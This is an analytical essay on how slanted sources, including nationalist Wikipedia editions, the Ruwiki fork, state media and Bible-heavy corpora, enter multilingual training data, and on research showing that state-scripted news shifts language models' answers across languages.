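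As Kharazian and colleagues summarize the results, the Dutch article focused on the "fall" of Srebrenica and the English one on the massacre that followed. The Croatian and Bosnian articles described the events as genocide. An early Serbian version played down the killings, and editors then repeatedly undid one another's changes to it. Creanga and colleagues, who also discuss the study, say the bias lay more in which facts editors chose than in how they phrased them.

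The Dutch article could emphasize the fall of the town without any coordination among its editors, because for Dutch readers that is the part of the story in which their own soldiers failed. The Croatian result is also a reason not to assume that a nationalist edition is unreliable on every subject. A Croatian nationalist who denies Ustasha crimes has no particular reason to deny Serbian ones, and an edition coming under far-right control could still call Srebrenica a genocide, as the courts did.

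Editors can shape a history by choosing sources, just as they can by choosing facts. Creanga and colleagues studied the articles on the Battle of Posada as they stood in February 2026. Only 2 of the 119 citations appeared in more than one edition. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro each citation, with up to 300 characters on either side of any mention of the author or title. They used the model to classify whether the citation supported a heroic Romanian defence, a treacherous trap for the Hungarians, a neutral account or a contested one.

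| Edition | Citations (implied by the percentages) | Pro-Romanian | Pro-Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 45 | 91% | 2% |
| Hungarian | 52 | 23% | 25% |
| English | 22 | 32% | 0% |

The paper describes the Hungarian set of references as smaller than the Romanian one, but its percentages fit only if the Hungarian set is the largest. The English article leans towards the Romanian side, though a reader might expect it to be neutral.

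The model rates how an editor used a historian, not the historian's own argument, because it reads the article's text around a citation. One patriotic paragraph with ten footnotes would count as ten pro-Romanian citations. One person checked the model's labels for half of the Romanian and English citations, and another checked all the Hungarian ones. The labels were reasonably consistent with their judgments, with agreement between 0.75 and 0.85 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

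### Articles that change with the years

Creanga and colleagues also scored 29 versions of articles on two later events, using snapshots from 2005, 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024. On their scale, 100 is the most intense version of the Romanian national story.

The figure for the Romanian article on Bessarabia fell from 76 in 2010 to 55 in 2024. The Russian figure moved between 30 and 65 for years, then rose to 72. For the articles on Vlad the Impaler's night attack, the Romanian figure reached 85 in 2020 and dropped to 72 in 2024. The Turkish figure fell from 70 to 65 over the whole period, while the English one stayed at 70.

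These figures suggest that a national account can soften even when no new group of editors takes control. If so, what a model says about an event depends partly on when its developers collected the text. The Russian score for 2024 is odd, because it rates the Russian article as more favourable to the Romanian side than the Romanian article was, even though the Russian article still said very little about Soviet deportations. Creanga and colleagues suggest that Russian editors may have grown more critical of Soviet expansion after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but they have no direct evidence of this.

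The scoring could also be responsible. Creanga and colleagues asked a language model which side an article favoured and how confident it was in that judgement. They converted the confidence into the score, so an article whose slant is easier to recognize can score higher even if the slant is no stronger. The prompt also gave the article's language and year. A model trained on text about the events of 2022 might rate a Russian article from 2024 differently just because of those labels. Leaving them out would have made a better test.

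The study covers only three events, all from Romanian history, and doesn't compare any of them across all five of its languages. It shows that neighbouring editions can differ widely in their accounts, but it can't establish how often they do.

### Do editors just cite the books they can read?

Most Romanians and Hungarians can't read each other's language. This alone may explain the tiny overlap in citations on Posada, without bad faith on anyone's part. Creanga and colleagues grant that it is part of the explanation.

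To find out how much of the split at Posada comes from national conflict, researchers would have to count shared citations in articles on uncontested subjects, such as a species of fish or a medieval bridge. If those articles also share only 2 sources in 119, the split isn't evidence of national conflict. Creanga and colleagues didn't include this comparison but recommend it for future work. They cite earlier research that found other editions use millions of sources that the English Wikipedia doesn't, which suggests that editions normally rely on different sources.

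The language barrier doesn't explain as easily why the lists lean in different directions. Hungarian editors face the same barrier as Romanian ones, but their article has a balanced set of citations. Hungarian historians may disagree more about the battle. Romanian historians may have stronger reasons to tell it in one way, because they treat the Hungarian defeat as part of the founding of their country. In that case the slant would come from Romanian scholarship, and the editors would have reproduced it faithfully.

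That explanation fails for the Croatian edition. Croatian and Serbian editors can read each other's historians, apart from some trouble with the Cyrillic alphabet. Professional historians in Croatia were also among those who called the Croatian articles false. The administrators had access to mainstream scholarship in their own language but preferred the deniers.

Editors who miss sources in good faith and editors who exclude them deliberately can have the same effect on a language model, because the text in its corpus is equally one-sided. The two problems need different remedies, though. Translated sources would help a Romanian editor who can't read Hungarian, but they would not have stopped an administrator who blocked people for citing such sources.

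### A Russian copy edited to fit the law

Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to copy and change its articles, so a government's supporters don't need to win over an edition's existing editors. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki in June 2023. It began as a copy of the Russian Wikipedia, and its editors then altered articles to comply with Russian law.

Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, compared more than 1.9 million articles in the fork, Ruwiki, with the originals on Russian Wikipedia, using data from May to September 2023. Over 97% were identical, and just under 1% were missing or inaccessible. Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 articles, or 1.75%, and in nearly half of these they had changed only tags, references, formatting and the like. But the originals of the changed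 articles received 14.2% of page views on Russian Wikipedia. Among articles linked to both Ukraine and Russia, 77.5% had changes.

The researchers had a language model summarize the edits, then sorted the summaries into groups. About 24% of the edits described occupied territory as part of Russia instead of Ukraine, for example by replacing "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic". Another 11% changed the wording used for the war, removing words such as "invasion". About 8% altered or removed information about sanctions. Ruwiki's editors also added many references to Russian government websites and deleted references to Ukrainian ones. Many of the remaining edits were routine, such as updates to tags and age warnings.

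The exact shares are uncertain because the same language model summarized the edits, named the groups, and checked whether each edit belonged in its group. The researchers also left out articles that Ruwiki had created from scratch. The finding that a large share of the edits concern Ukraine doesn't depend on that model alone, since simple counts of place names and deleted categories also support it.

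Ruwiki's editors may be employees. They made 53% of their edits on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 Universal Time, compared with 40% on the Russian Wikipedia, and edited little at weekends. Trokhymovych and colleagues call these standard office hours, although in Moscow they run from 11 a.m. to 8 p.m. The researchers add that Russian Wikipedia's editors may be spread over more time zones, which would make their activity look less regular.

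Medeyko has announced plans to use Ruwiki to train language models. A developer who chose it over the original would get almost the same encyclopedia, except on the war and a few other sensitive subjects. Someone who quickly compared random articles would probably miss the difference.

The original may also become harder to reach. In November 2026 Russian prosecutors warned the Wikimedia Foundation that they could declare it an "undesirable organisation", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026). If they did, the authorities would block its websites, and Russians who worked or volunteered for it, even abroad, would face legal risk. Russian editors would have a strong reason to stop, and those who continued might be even less typical of Russian speakers than today's editors are.

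### The English edition and the Holocaust in Poland

The English edition has thousands of regular editors, which gives it more protection. For *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024), Kurek, Budak and Gilbert interviewed people who maintained its articles on the war in Ukraine and found no clear evidence of an organized pro-Russian operation in 2022 and 2023. Administrators had quickly restricted many of the articles to experienced editors, and the community doesn't accept Russian state media as reliable. These defences may have worked, or Russia may not have attempted such an operation. One interviewee believed that paid pro-Russian editors had been active from 2014 to 2016.

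Other parts of the English edition have fared worse. In 2019 the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that the edition's article on a Nazi camp in Warsaw had for about 15 years stated as fact that the Germans gassed some 200,000 Poles there. The camp existed, but historians have found no evidence for the gassings.

The historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein argued in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023) that a small group of editors had spent over a decade promoting a version of history favoured by Polish nationalists. They said this version minimized Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles had done to save Jews, and overstated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis. They examined 25 articles and nearly 300 of the pages where editors discuss and settle disputes, and they interviewed editors.

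Some of the editors criticized in the essay published replies, saying that it contained errors, quoted them selectively and presented ordinary disagreements over sources as a campaign. They also said it repeated the complaints of an editor whom Wikipedia had banned for harassment. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that handles the English edition's worst disputes, opened a case in 2023 and barred some of the people involved from editing on the subject. The committee rules on editors' conduct, not historical truth, so its decision doesn't settle who was right about the articles.

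Grabowski and Klein's evidence is strongest where they compare a passage with the scholarship it cites, because any historian can check the result. It is weaker on the editors' intentions, which are hard to infer from edits, and on how widespread the problem was, because they didn't choose the 25 articles at random. Even on their account, nobody had taken over the English edition. The editors they accused did not control its elections or its Arbitration Committee, and their opponents could keep appealing.

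The English edition's size protects it less than it seems to, because its editors are spread unevenly across subjects. A volunteer who fights climate misinformation on several editions told Kharazian and colleagues that the less visible English articles often lack enough editors to watch them. Thousands of people may follow the article on the Second World War, but far fewer have the time and know enough Polish to check a footnote about a single village in 1942. On a subject like that, a few determined editors can have as much influence as they would in a small edition.

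## How much of a language's training text comes from a few sources?

A small group of editors can influence a language model more when the model has little other text in their language to learn from. The amount of text varies widely between languages. FineWeb2, a large open collection of web text, contains 589 billion words of Russian and 6.6 billion of Croatian, while many of its smallest languages have fewer than 20 documents each.

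### How developers build a multilingual corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed 96 of its snapshots, dating from 2013 to April 2024. They blocked adult sites, extracted the text from each page and set aside the English pages, about 40% of the total. They then identified the language of each remaining page, removed duplicates and filtered out junk.

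Their software guesses a page's language from short sequences of letters and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. They kept the pages that scored above a cutoff, which they calculated separately for each language from the spread of its scores:

cutoff = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

Mistakes in identifying a page's language do the most harm to a small language with a larger relative. In some cases, more than 90% of the pages labeled as the small language were really in the larger one, so the researchers added a check for distinctive words. The software also seems to have trouble telling Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian apart. FineWeb2 labels 21.2 million documents as Bosnian and only 6.2 million as Croatian, although Croatia has more people, so many of the "Bosnian" documents are probably Croatian or Serbian.

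To find near-copies, Penedo and colleagues compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents. Let s be the number of sequences the two share, divided by the number that appear in either. With their settings, the chance that the software treats the pair as duplicates is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

The chance that deduplication matches two documents is about 92% when their similarity is 0.8, but only 5% when it is 0.5. If ten newspapers print a news agency's report unchanged, the corpus keeps one copy, but a paper that rewrites half of it will probably add a second. The researchers also recorded how many copies each document had, and repeated some documents up to ten times in training. Documents with a moderate number of copies usually had the best quality and were repeated most, so being copied can increase a text's weight even after the copies are removed.

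Old snapshots can also preserve Croatian Wikipedia pages from the nationalist takeover that editors have since corrected.

Finally, the researchers filtered out pages with, for example, too much repetition or too few lines ending in punctuation. They based several of the cutoffs on each language's Wikipedia. One method set the cutoff at the point where it would reject a tenth of the Wikipedia articles. The editors of a small Wikipedia therefore help define what counts as normal prose in their language, though these rules concern a page's form and not its opinions. Wikipedia was sometimes a poor model even of form, because in some languages it contained so much English that the first lists of common words were partly English.

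### The Bible in the smallest languages

FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of a language and a script, so Serbian counts twice, once in Latin letters and once in Cyrillic. In 1,320 of them, or 71%, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. The Bible accounts for most of this, and Wikipedia supplies only a small fraction of the text in most of these languages.

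Penedo and colleagues labelled the most common websites by hand. Their list of Bible sites includes the official sites of the Jehovah's Witnesses and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so the category covers religious teaching as well as scripture. The category may also be too large because, for many languages, the Bible was the only clean text available to train the language identifier. An identifier trained on scripture may fail to recognize the same language in other kinds of text, such as football reports.

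Missionary priorities explain much of the pattern. *Context Volume Drives Performance* (2026), a study of translation into Dhao, an Indonesian language with fewer than 5,000 speakers, cites a count by the Wycliffe Global Alliance, a network of Bible translation organizations. In that count, 2,574 languages had a complete New Testament by August 2025, but only 776 had a complete Old Testament. Translators usually begin with the New Testament because it contains the core of Christian teaching. Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) warned in *Lost in Translation* that text in low-resource languages is often limited to religious works and Wikipedia, or consists of bad translations and nonsense.

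The count of 1,320 gives every language equal weight, however small its collection. Of the 1,868 collections, 642 have no more than 100 documents, which is too few to teach a model much.

### Does religious text colour what a model writes?

A single source can shape a model's output, at least in translation. Researchers working with speakers of Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language of Brazil, adapted an existing model to translate the language into English. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) reports that when they used only the Bible as training text, all 15 outputs in a random sample contained biblical language. A sentence about birds singing in the evening became "the spirit of the spirit is in the spirit".

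Adding dictionary examples removed most of the problem. The researchers found possible traces of the Bible in 14 of 300 outputs (4.7%). Some of these are doubtful, such as the word "bagel", but two were unmistakable. One said that a man "killed three of the jesus" instead of three tapirs. Yet the version with both the Bible and the dictionary translated everyday sentences better than the version with the dictionary alone. The researchers still advised against releasing it for general use.

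A lack of other text can also make a model worse at translating everyday words. *Embedding Initialization for Unseen Low-resource Languages in Multilingual NMT* (2026) describes a model that translates Limbum, a language of Cameroon, into English. Its developers trained it on 5,904 pairs of New Testament sentences and 1,166 dictionary entries. When they left out the dictionary entries, its score on New Testament sentences barely changed, from 47.95 to 47.44, but its score on the everyday words in the dictionary fell from 25.48 to 15.30.

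Some evidence from speech recognition suggests that training on a narrow source has little effect on a model's vocabulary. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) compared systems trained on religious recordings with systems trained on people reading Wikipedia aloud. Across 51 languages, the religious training raised the share of words typical of the religious texts by only 0.7 percentage points. However, the list of such words was crude and included "you" and "that". A speech recognizer also has to match a recording, whereas a chatbot has much more freedom in what it writes.

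Some developers avoid the risk by leaving scripture out, which can remove most of the available text. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) excluded scripture, citing the role that spreading Christianity played in colonial history.

None of these experiments included questions about the past. The closest evidence on chatbots comes from *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), which tested 20 models with questions about converting from one religion to another. Every model favoured some religions, but not always the same ones. According to the paper, this suggests that post-training matters as well as the training text. That is plausible, but the companies' training texts also differ, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

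### State media in the crawl

State media are outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including both the BBC and Russia's RT. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* matched a database of these outlets to the web addresses in the training datasets FineWeb2 and FineWeb, its English counterpart, and found 118 million articles. The database rates each outlet's independence on a seven-level scale, and the paper counts the three least independent levels as controlled. The last column here is the product of the two percentages the paper reports.

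| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Croatian | 1.2% | 85.2% | 1.0% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
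| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% | 0.1% |

The other 41.5% of Uyghur state media pages come from outlets with no rating, as do most of the remaining Belarusian ones, so the controlled shares for those two languages are minimums. The ratings also don't show which government controls an outlet. In 2025 the database reclassified the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. Radio Free Asia has long published in Uyghur, so the Uyghur figure may include both pages that give Beijing's account of Xinjiang and American-funded pages that contradict it.

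The Serbian figure is less informative than it looks because most of Serbia's state media is probably labelled Bosnian, where a developer checking the Serbian data wouldn't find it. Serbia's state media supplied 991,000 pages in languages other than English, but the text labelled Serbian, in both scripts, contains only about 250,000 state media pages from all countries combined. The text labelled Bosnian contains about a million state media pages, 93% of them from controlled outlets.

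State outlets publish a great deal in Russian and Chinese, but so do many others. Counting by website also misses official articles that commercial newspapers reprint. Waight and colleagues' search for official wording can catch these.

### Why controlled outlets' share rose in English

Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* traces this to two sudden changes. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold because publishers had begun blocking web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Independent broadcasters may object to AI companies using their journalism without payment, whereas a government that wants to spread its version of events has little reason to block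 crawlers.

Applying the 2025 ratings to every year exaggerates the change a little. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

Controlled outlets are still a small part of the English web. All state media together fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Controlled outlets therefore rose from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to about 0.01%. These figures exclude private newspapers, which supply much of the English-language news, and the audit didn't measure how many of those newspapers now refuse crawlers.

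### Whose writing passes a quality filter?

Developers often go beyond simple rules and train a program to recognize good text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) used US school newspapers to show that such a program can favour some people's writing. The researchers rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for its 2020 model GPT-3. The filter learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular news articles from random web pages, then scored new pages by how closely they resembled the first group.

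The researchers applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 high schools. Newspapers scored higher if their schools were larger or in wealthier, better educated or more urban areas. Each effect was modest. Where home values were twice as high, for example, scores were one percentage point higher. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers. Subject mattered more. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food.

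In a smaller test in the same study, Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the filter's scores for articles from news sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable and its scores for articles from sites they rate as unreliable. This result is more worrying for contested history, because a well-written denial of a massacre could pass the filter as easily as an honest account.

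Newer filters often select for educational value. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on an open model for 35 languages including Croatian, describes one that scores each page from 0 to 5. The developers built it from text that an English classifier had rated, translated into the other languages, so judgments about English text affect how they use Croatian text. They sorted the pages into three tiers and saved the top tier for the later phases of training. A nationalist history written like a textbook might score well, but the report includes no test of this.

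Nobody has built these filters for some smaller languages, so text in those languages isn't filtered this way. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) reports that developers of the Swiss model Apertus kept the best-scoring 33% of web documents in languages that had a quality filter and a random 33% in the others.

### Why Wikipedia counts for more than its size

Wikipedia is clean, free to reuse and available in hundreds of languages, so developers often add it separately from the web crawl. The EuroLLM-22B team classed it as higher-quality data in every language. The English data in that category also included scientific papers and books from the start, while Wikipedia was the only source for Croatian.

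Developers also increase the share of such data as training goes on. In tests for an earlier model in the series, *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) set higher-quality data at 34% of the second phase, though this data includes much more than Wikipedia. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, lists Wikipedia among 35 high-quality datasets for the last phase. Its developers got their best result, measured by how well the model predicted unseen text, when they raised the share of this data. That measure doesn't show whether what the model says about history is fair.

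The Croatian Wikipedia's share of Croatian training text depends on whether we count documents or words. FineWeb2 has 6.2 million Croatian documents containing 6.6 billion words. Kharazian and colleagues counted 213,000 articles in the Croatian Wikipedia. If we added these to the web text, they would make up 3.3% of the documents. But articles can be short, while the average web document here has nearly 1,070 words. If we assume, without having measured it, that the average article has 300 words, Wikipedia would have 64 million words, or 1.0% of the total.

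Now suppose the developer repeats Wikipedia r times. With W words of Wikipedia and N words of other text, its share becomes

rW / (rW + N).

Discarding web text has a similar effect, because it makes N smaller.

| Times the model sees each article | Wikipedia's share with all the web text | Wikipedia's share with a third of the web text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 22.5% |

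This calculation is the same whether the developer keeps the best third of the web pages or a random third. A source that began as 1% of the words can end up as more than a fifth of the model's Croatian training text.

A developer can also choose a source's share of the training text first, which then determines how often the source is repeated. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies this choice for scarce sources, including text in small languages. If a model is to train on 10 billion words of Croatian, with 5% from Wikipedia, it needs 500 million words from Wikipedia. Croatian Wikipedia has 64 million, so the model will train on each article about eight times.

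These estimates are rough. Wikipedia's starting share would almost double if its average article had 600 words, and would fall to 0.4% if all the text labelled Bosnian were added to the Croatian total. The crawl already contains some Wikipedia pages. A model presumably learns less from the tenth reading of an article than from the first, so Wikipedia's influence may not grow as fast as its share.

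### Which writers dominate in which languages

Bible translators and religious publishers usually produce most of the training text in the smallest languages. They have a strong viewpoint, but most of what they publish isn't about local history. A model that learned such a language mainly from scripture would have to get its account of a colonial massacre from text in English or another large language, probably written by outsiders.

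No single group writes most of the text in a mid-sized language. Wikipedia's editors matter most where developers give the encyclopedia extra weight, as in the Croatian example. State journalists may matter as much or more in Belarusian, or in Serbian once the mislabelled pages are included. Which group has more influence on a particular model depends partly on decisions its developers make for other reasons, such as improving its test scores.

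In English, Russian or Chinese, neither group accounts for more than a small share of the web text. The most prominent community is a broader one of journalists and other educated people who write for large websites. Gururangan and colleagues studied an open copy of the training text for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and found that 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents. British and American news organizations were among the most common sources. That collection is more concentrated than the web as a whole because it contains only pages that were popular on the discussion site Reddit.

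All of these shares are measured across a whole language. Wikipedia or a state broadcaster could have a far larger or smaller share of the pages that discuss Jasenovac. FineWeb2 is public, so researchers could search it for pages about a list of disputed events and count how many pages on each event come from each kind of source.

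## Does the training text cause the slant, and why does it depend on language?

In an experiment published in Nature in May 2026, Waight and colleagues showed that training a small model on Chinese state-coordinated media makes its answers more favourable to the Chinese government, especially when the questions are in Chinese. Showing that such text explains the answers of commercial chatbots is harder, because only the companies that make them can change what the models learn from. It also isn't obvious why the language of the question should matter, since a model uses the same weights for every language.

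### What a model shares between languages

For each token, a model stores a list of numbers called an embedding, which training adjusts. To answer a question, the model looks up the embeddings of the question's tokens and passes them through a stack of layers that transform them. Croatian and Persian questions go through the same layers. Training text in one language can therefore change answers in any other, though the size of the effect depends on what the two languages have in common.

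Shared tokens are the simplest link between languages. "Srebrenica" is spelled the same in Croatian, Dutch and English, so text in all three adjusts the same embeddings. The Serbian Cyrillic spelling, "Сребреница", splits into different tokens, so a model has to learn that both spellings name the same town before text with one spelling can help it with the other.

In 2023 Qi, Fernández and Bisazza studied whether models answer the same factual questions consistently across languages. According to Waight and colleagues, the study found that vocabulary overlap between two languages was a key predictor of consistency. Waight and colleagues also cite research showing that some regions of a model's weights matter mainly for one family of languages. Some of what a model learns from Croatian text may therefore mostly affect what it says in Croatian and related languages.

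In 2024 Wendler and colleagues examined the middle layers of Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained mostly on English, while it worked in other languages. These layers often favoured the English word for an answer, and later layers switched to the word in the right language. Researchers describe English as the model's internal pivot. An English account of a famous war might influence a Croatian answer through this pivot.

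*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) offers an explanation of why models often can't use a fact learned in one language when answering in another. In a controlled experiment, models formed separate representations of the same fact for each language, then made up answers in one language to questions they could answer in another. This separation happened very early in training and depended on how easily a model could identify the language and how much the language revealed about the facts.

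This is probably a problem for contested history. If Turkish texts about Vlad the Impaler's night attack usually continue one way and Romanian texts another, a model will predict the next word better by keeping the two accounts separate. This is only an inference, because the experiment didn't test rival accounts of the past. Merging the accounts wouldn't necessarily be fairer either, because the model might then give everyone the version that appears in the most text.

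Tests can also overstate how much knowledge transfers between languages. A model may pick the right answer in Persian through a loose association, such as one between a French-sounding name and the option "Paris". In the strictest version of their Persian experiment, Oji and colleagues used incorrect options that gave no such clues and found very limited signs of transfer from English.

### How the six studies fit together

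One referee of the Nature paper thought its main result was largely to be expected, since models reflect their training text. Waight and colleagues replied that the result could easily have been different. Shared layers might have blended the languages. Post-training might also have removed the slant, because companies steer their models towards values that the researchers suspect seldom favour authoritarian governments.

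| Study | What the researchers compared | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Open training text | Chinese web pages with state-coordinated articles | Official wording is in the text |
| Memorized phrases | Models' endings with the real endings of official phrases | Commercial models have probably trained on that wording |
| Continued pretraining | Copies of one model trained on different Chinese text | The text causes a change in that model |
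| Chinese and English questions | Answers to the same question in two languages | The language of the question changes the answer |
| Real users' questions | The same, with questions that people had really asked | The difference also appears with ordinary questions |
| 37 countries | Press freedom with the language gap | The two are correlated |

The researchers changed the training text only in the continued pretraining study, so only that study directly tests whether the text causes a slant. Changing the language of a question is also an experiment, but it can't show why the language matters.

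### Official wording in open training text

The Communist Party's Publicity Department and other central bodies script some of the articles that Chinese newspapers print. In earlier work, Waight and colleagues identified about 530,000 such articles from 2012 to 2022. They then added 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared the whole collection with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl.

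To compare two documents, they counted how often each sequence of five words occurs in each. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the counts for sequence i, the similarity is

Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²).

This score is 0 when the documents have no sequence in common and 1 when they are identical. The researchers counted any pair that scored at least 0.2 as a match. Two 500-word pages would reach that score if they shared one passage of just over 100 words. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

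About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24.0% depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, it was close to the average.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from websites the researchers could identify as government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included one for reading novels. Most matching pages shared a passage or two with official articles rather than reprinting them. Waight and colleagues think most matches probably come from standard official language spreading across the Chinese internet. So a matching page isn't always propaganda. A critic's page that quoted a party resolution at length would match too.

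When the researchers searched for both by their wording, they found this material to be about 12 times as common in CulturaX as text from Chinese Wikipedia. They also report a ratio of 41, but that compares pages on any website that contain official wording with only the pages from Wikipedia's own address.

Even 12 may be too high for many models, because developers often add Wikipedia separately. The Chinese edition had about 1.4 million articles when the researchers collected it. If a developer added all of them to CulturaX, documents with official wording would outnumber Wikipedia articles by only a little over two to one. But Wikipedia covers every subject, so official wording could still be far more common in the pages about Chinese politics.

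### Phrases that commercial models have memorized

To test commercial models, whose training text is secret, Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 that are typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorized if the number of single-character changes needed to turn one ending into the other was less than 40% of the number of characters in the longer ending.

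The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases, many of which were website disclaimers and copyright notices. For one official phrase that began with a formula about being guided by Xi Jinping's thought, the model supplied the exact continuation about the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences".

A slogan might simply be easy to guess. To check, the researchers searched about 9.5 million documents for every continuation of each ten-word opening and calculated the opening's entropy,

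H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of cases with continuation i. Entropy is zero if an opening always continues in the same way, and it rises as the continuation becomes harder to predict. Only 6% of the official openings had a single continuation, compared with 44% of the others. The official phrases were therefore harder to guess, which makes memorization the better explanation.

Party slogans appear in so many places that a model could learn them without training on a scripted article, so Waight and colleagues also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these as well, which is better evidence that the articles were in the training text. But a model can reproduce a slogan without describing the government the way the slogan does, so memorization alone doesn't show that a model's answers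 have changed.

### Training a model on scripted news

Waight and colleagues tested the effect on answers by continuing to pretrain the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Its original training text contained very little Chinese and almost certainly no more than traces of state-coordinated media. They trained one copy on scripted news and a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They trained the third on random Chinese pages from CulturaX, after removing anything that resembled official articles.

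The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens and saved a version after every 6,400. They gave all the saved versions the same brief training in following instructions, mostly in English, and then asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared every answer with the original model's answer and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o should choose the saved version's answer about half the time.

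After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news (at most 3.3 million tokens), the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on unscripted news or ordinary web pages also made the model more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages said yes. The model trained on unscripted news said no and called the system a hybrid, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

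The scripted and unscripted articles covered similar subjects, so the difference between them comes mostly from how the government's writers treated those subjects. Ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable to China, even with official wording filtered out, so deleting every scripted article from a corpus probably wouldn't remove the whole slant. Censorship could explain what remains, since many critical pages are missing from the Chinese web, and so could ordinary patriotism.

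The researchers found the same pattern in the newer Llama 3.1, so the result doesn't depend on one model. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China. The effect weakened when the researchers translated the instruction-training data into Chinese, which suggests that post-training in the language of the question can offset part of a slant from pretraining.

The same referee objected that companies don't train models this way. In a commercial model's corpus, official articles are a small part of the Chinese text and are mixed with neutral and critical writing, whereas this model was trained on almost nothing but official articles during the experiment. Waight and colleagues answered that official wording is not a small part of the text about leaders and institutions. They agree, however, that text used late in training affects models more strongly, and that they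 don't know how closely the experiment resembles what companies do.

The experiment shows that scripted news can slant a model, and that a small amount is enough under favourable conditions, but not how much of a commercial model's slant comes from such news. Measuring that would require training large models from scratch with different amounts of scripted news mixed into a full corpus, which the researchers say is prohibitively expensive.

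### Which other languages changed

Waight and colleagues also asked the scripted-news model the questions about China in other languages. The effect was largest in simplified Chinese, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese changed less.

Traditional Chinese is weak evidence about transfer because it is the same language in a different form of the script. Vietnamese is more informative because it has borrowed many words from Chinese but uses the Latin alphabet. The small effect in Vietnamese suggests that shared tokens matter more than shared linguistic history.

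If this holds elsewhere, a slant in Croatian text should affect answers in Bosnian and Latin-script Serbian more than answers in Cyrillic Serbian. A Serbian speaker might then get a different account of the Ustasha by switching alphabets. The researchers didn't test these languages.

English answers about China also became more favourable, though by less than the Chinese ones. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) studies how facts learned in other languages reach English, whereas research on shared knowledge often examines what smaller languages gain from English. Transfer into English matters for contested history because it could bring a local community's account to people who don't read its language.

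### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, including how to evaluate Mao Zedong's legacy. They then translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer came from the Chinese question, chose the one that was more positive about the leader, institution or country.

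For the 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, though they clearly favoured the Chinese answer on some of these questions and the English one on others.

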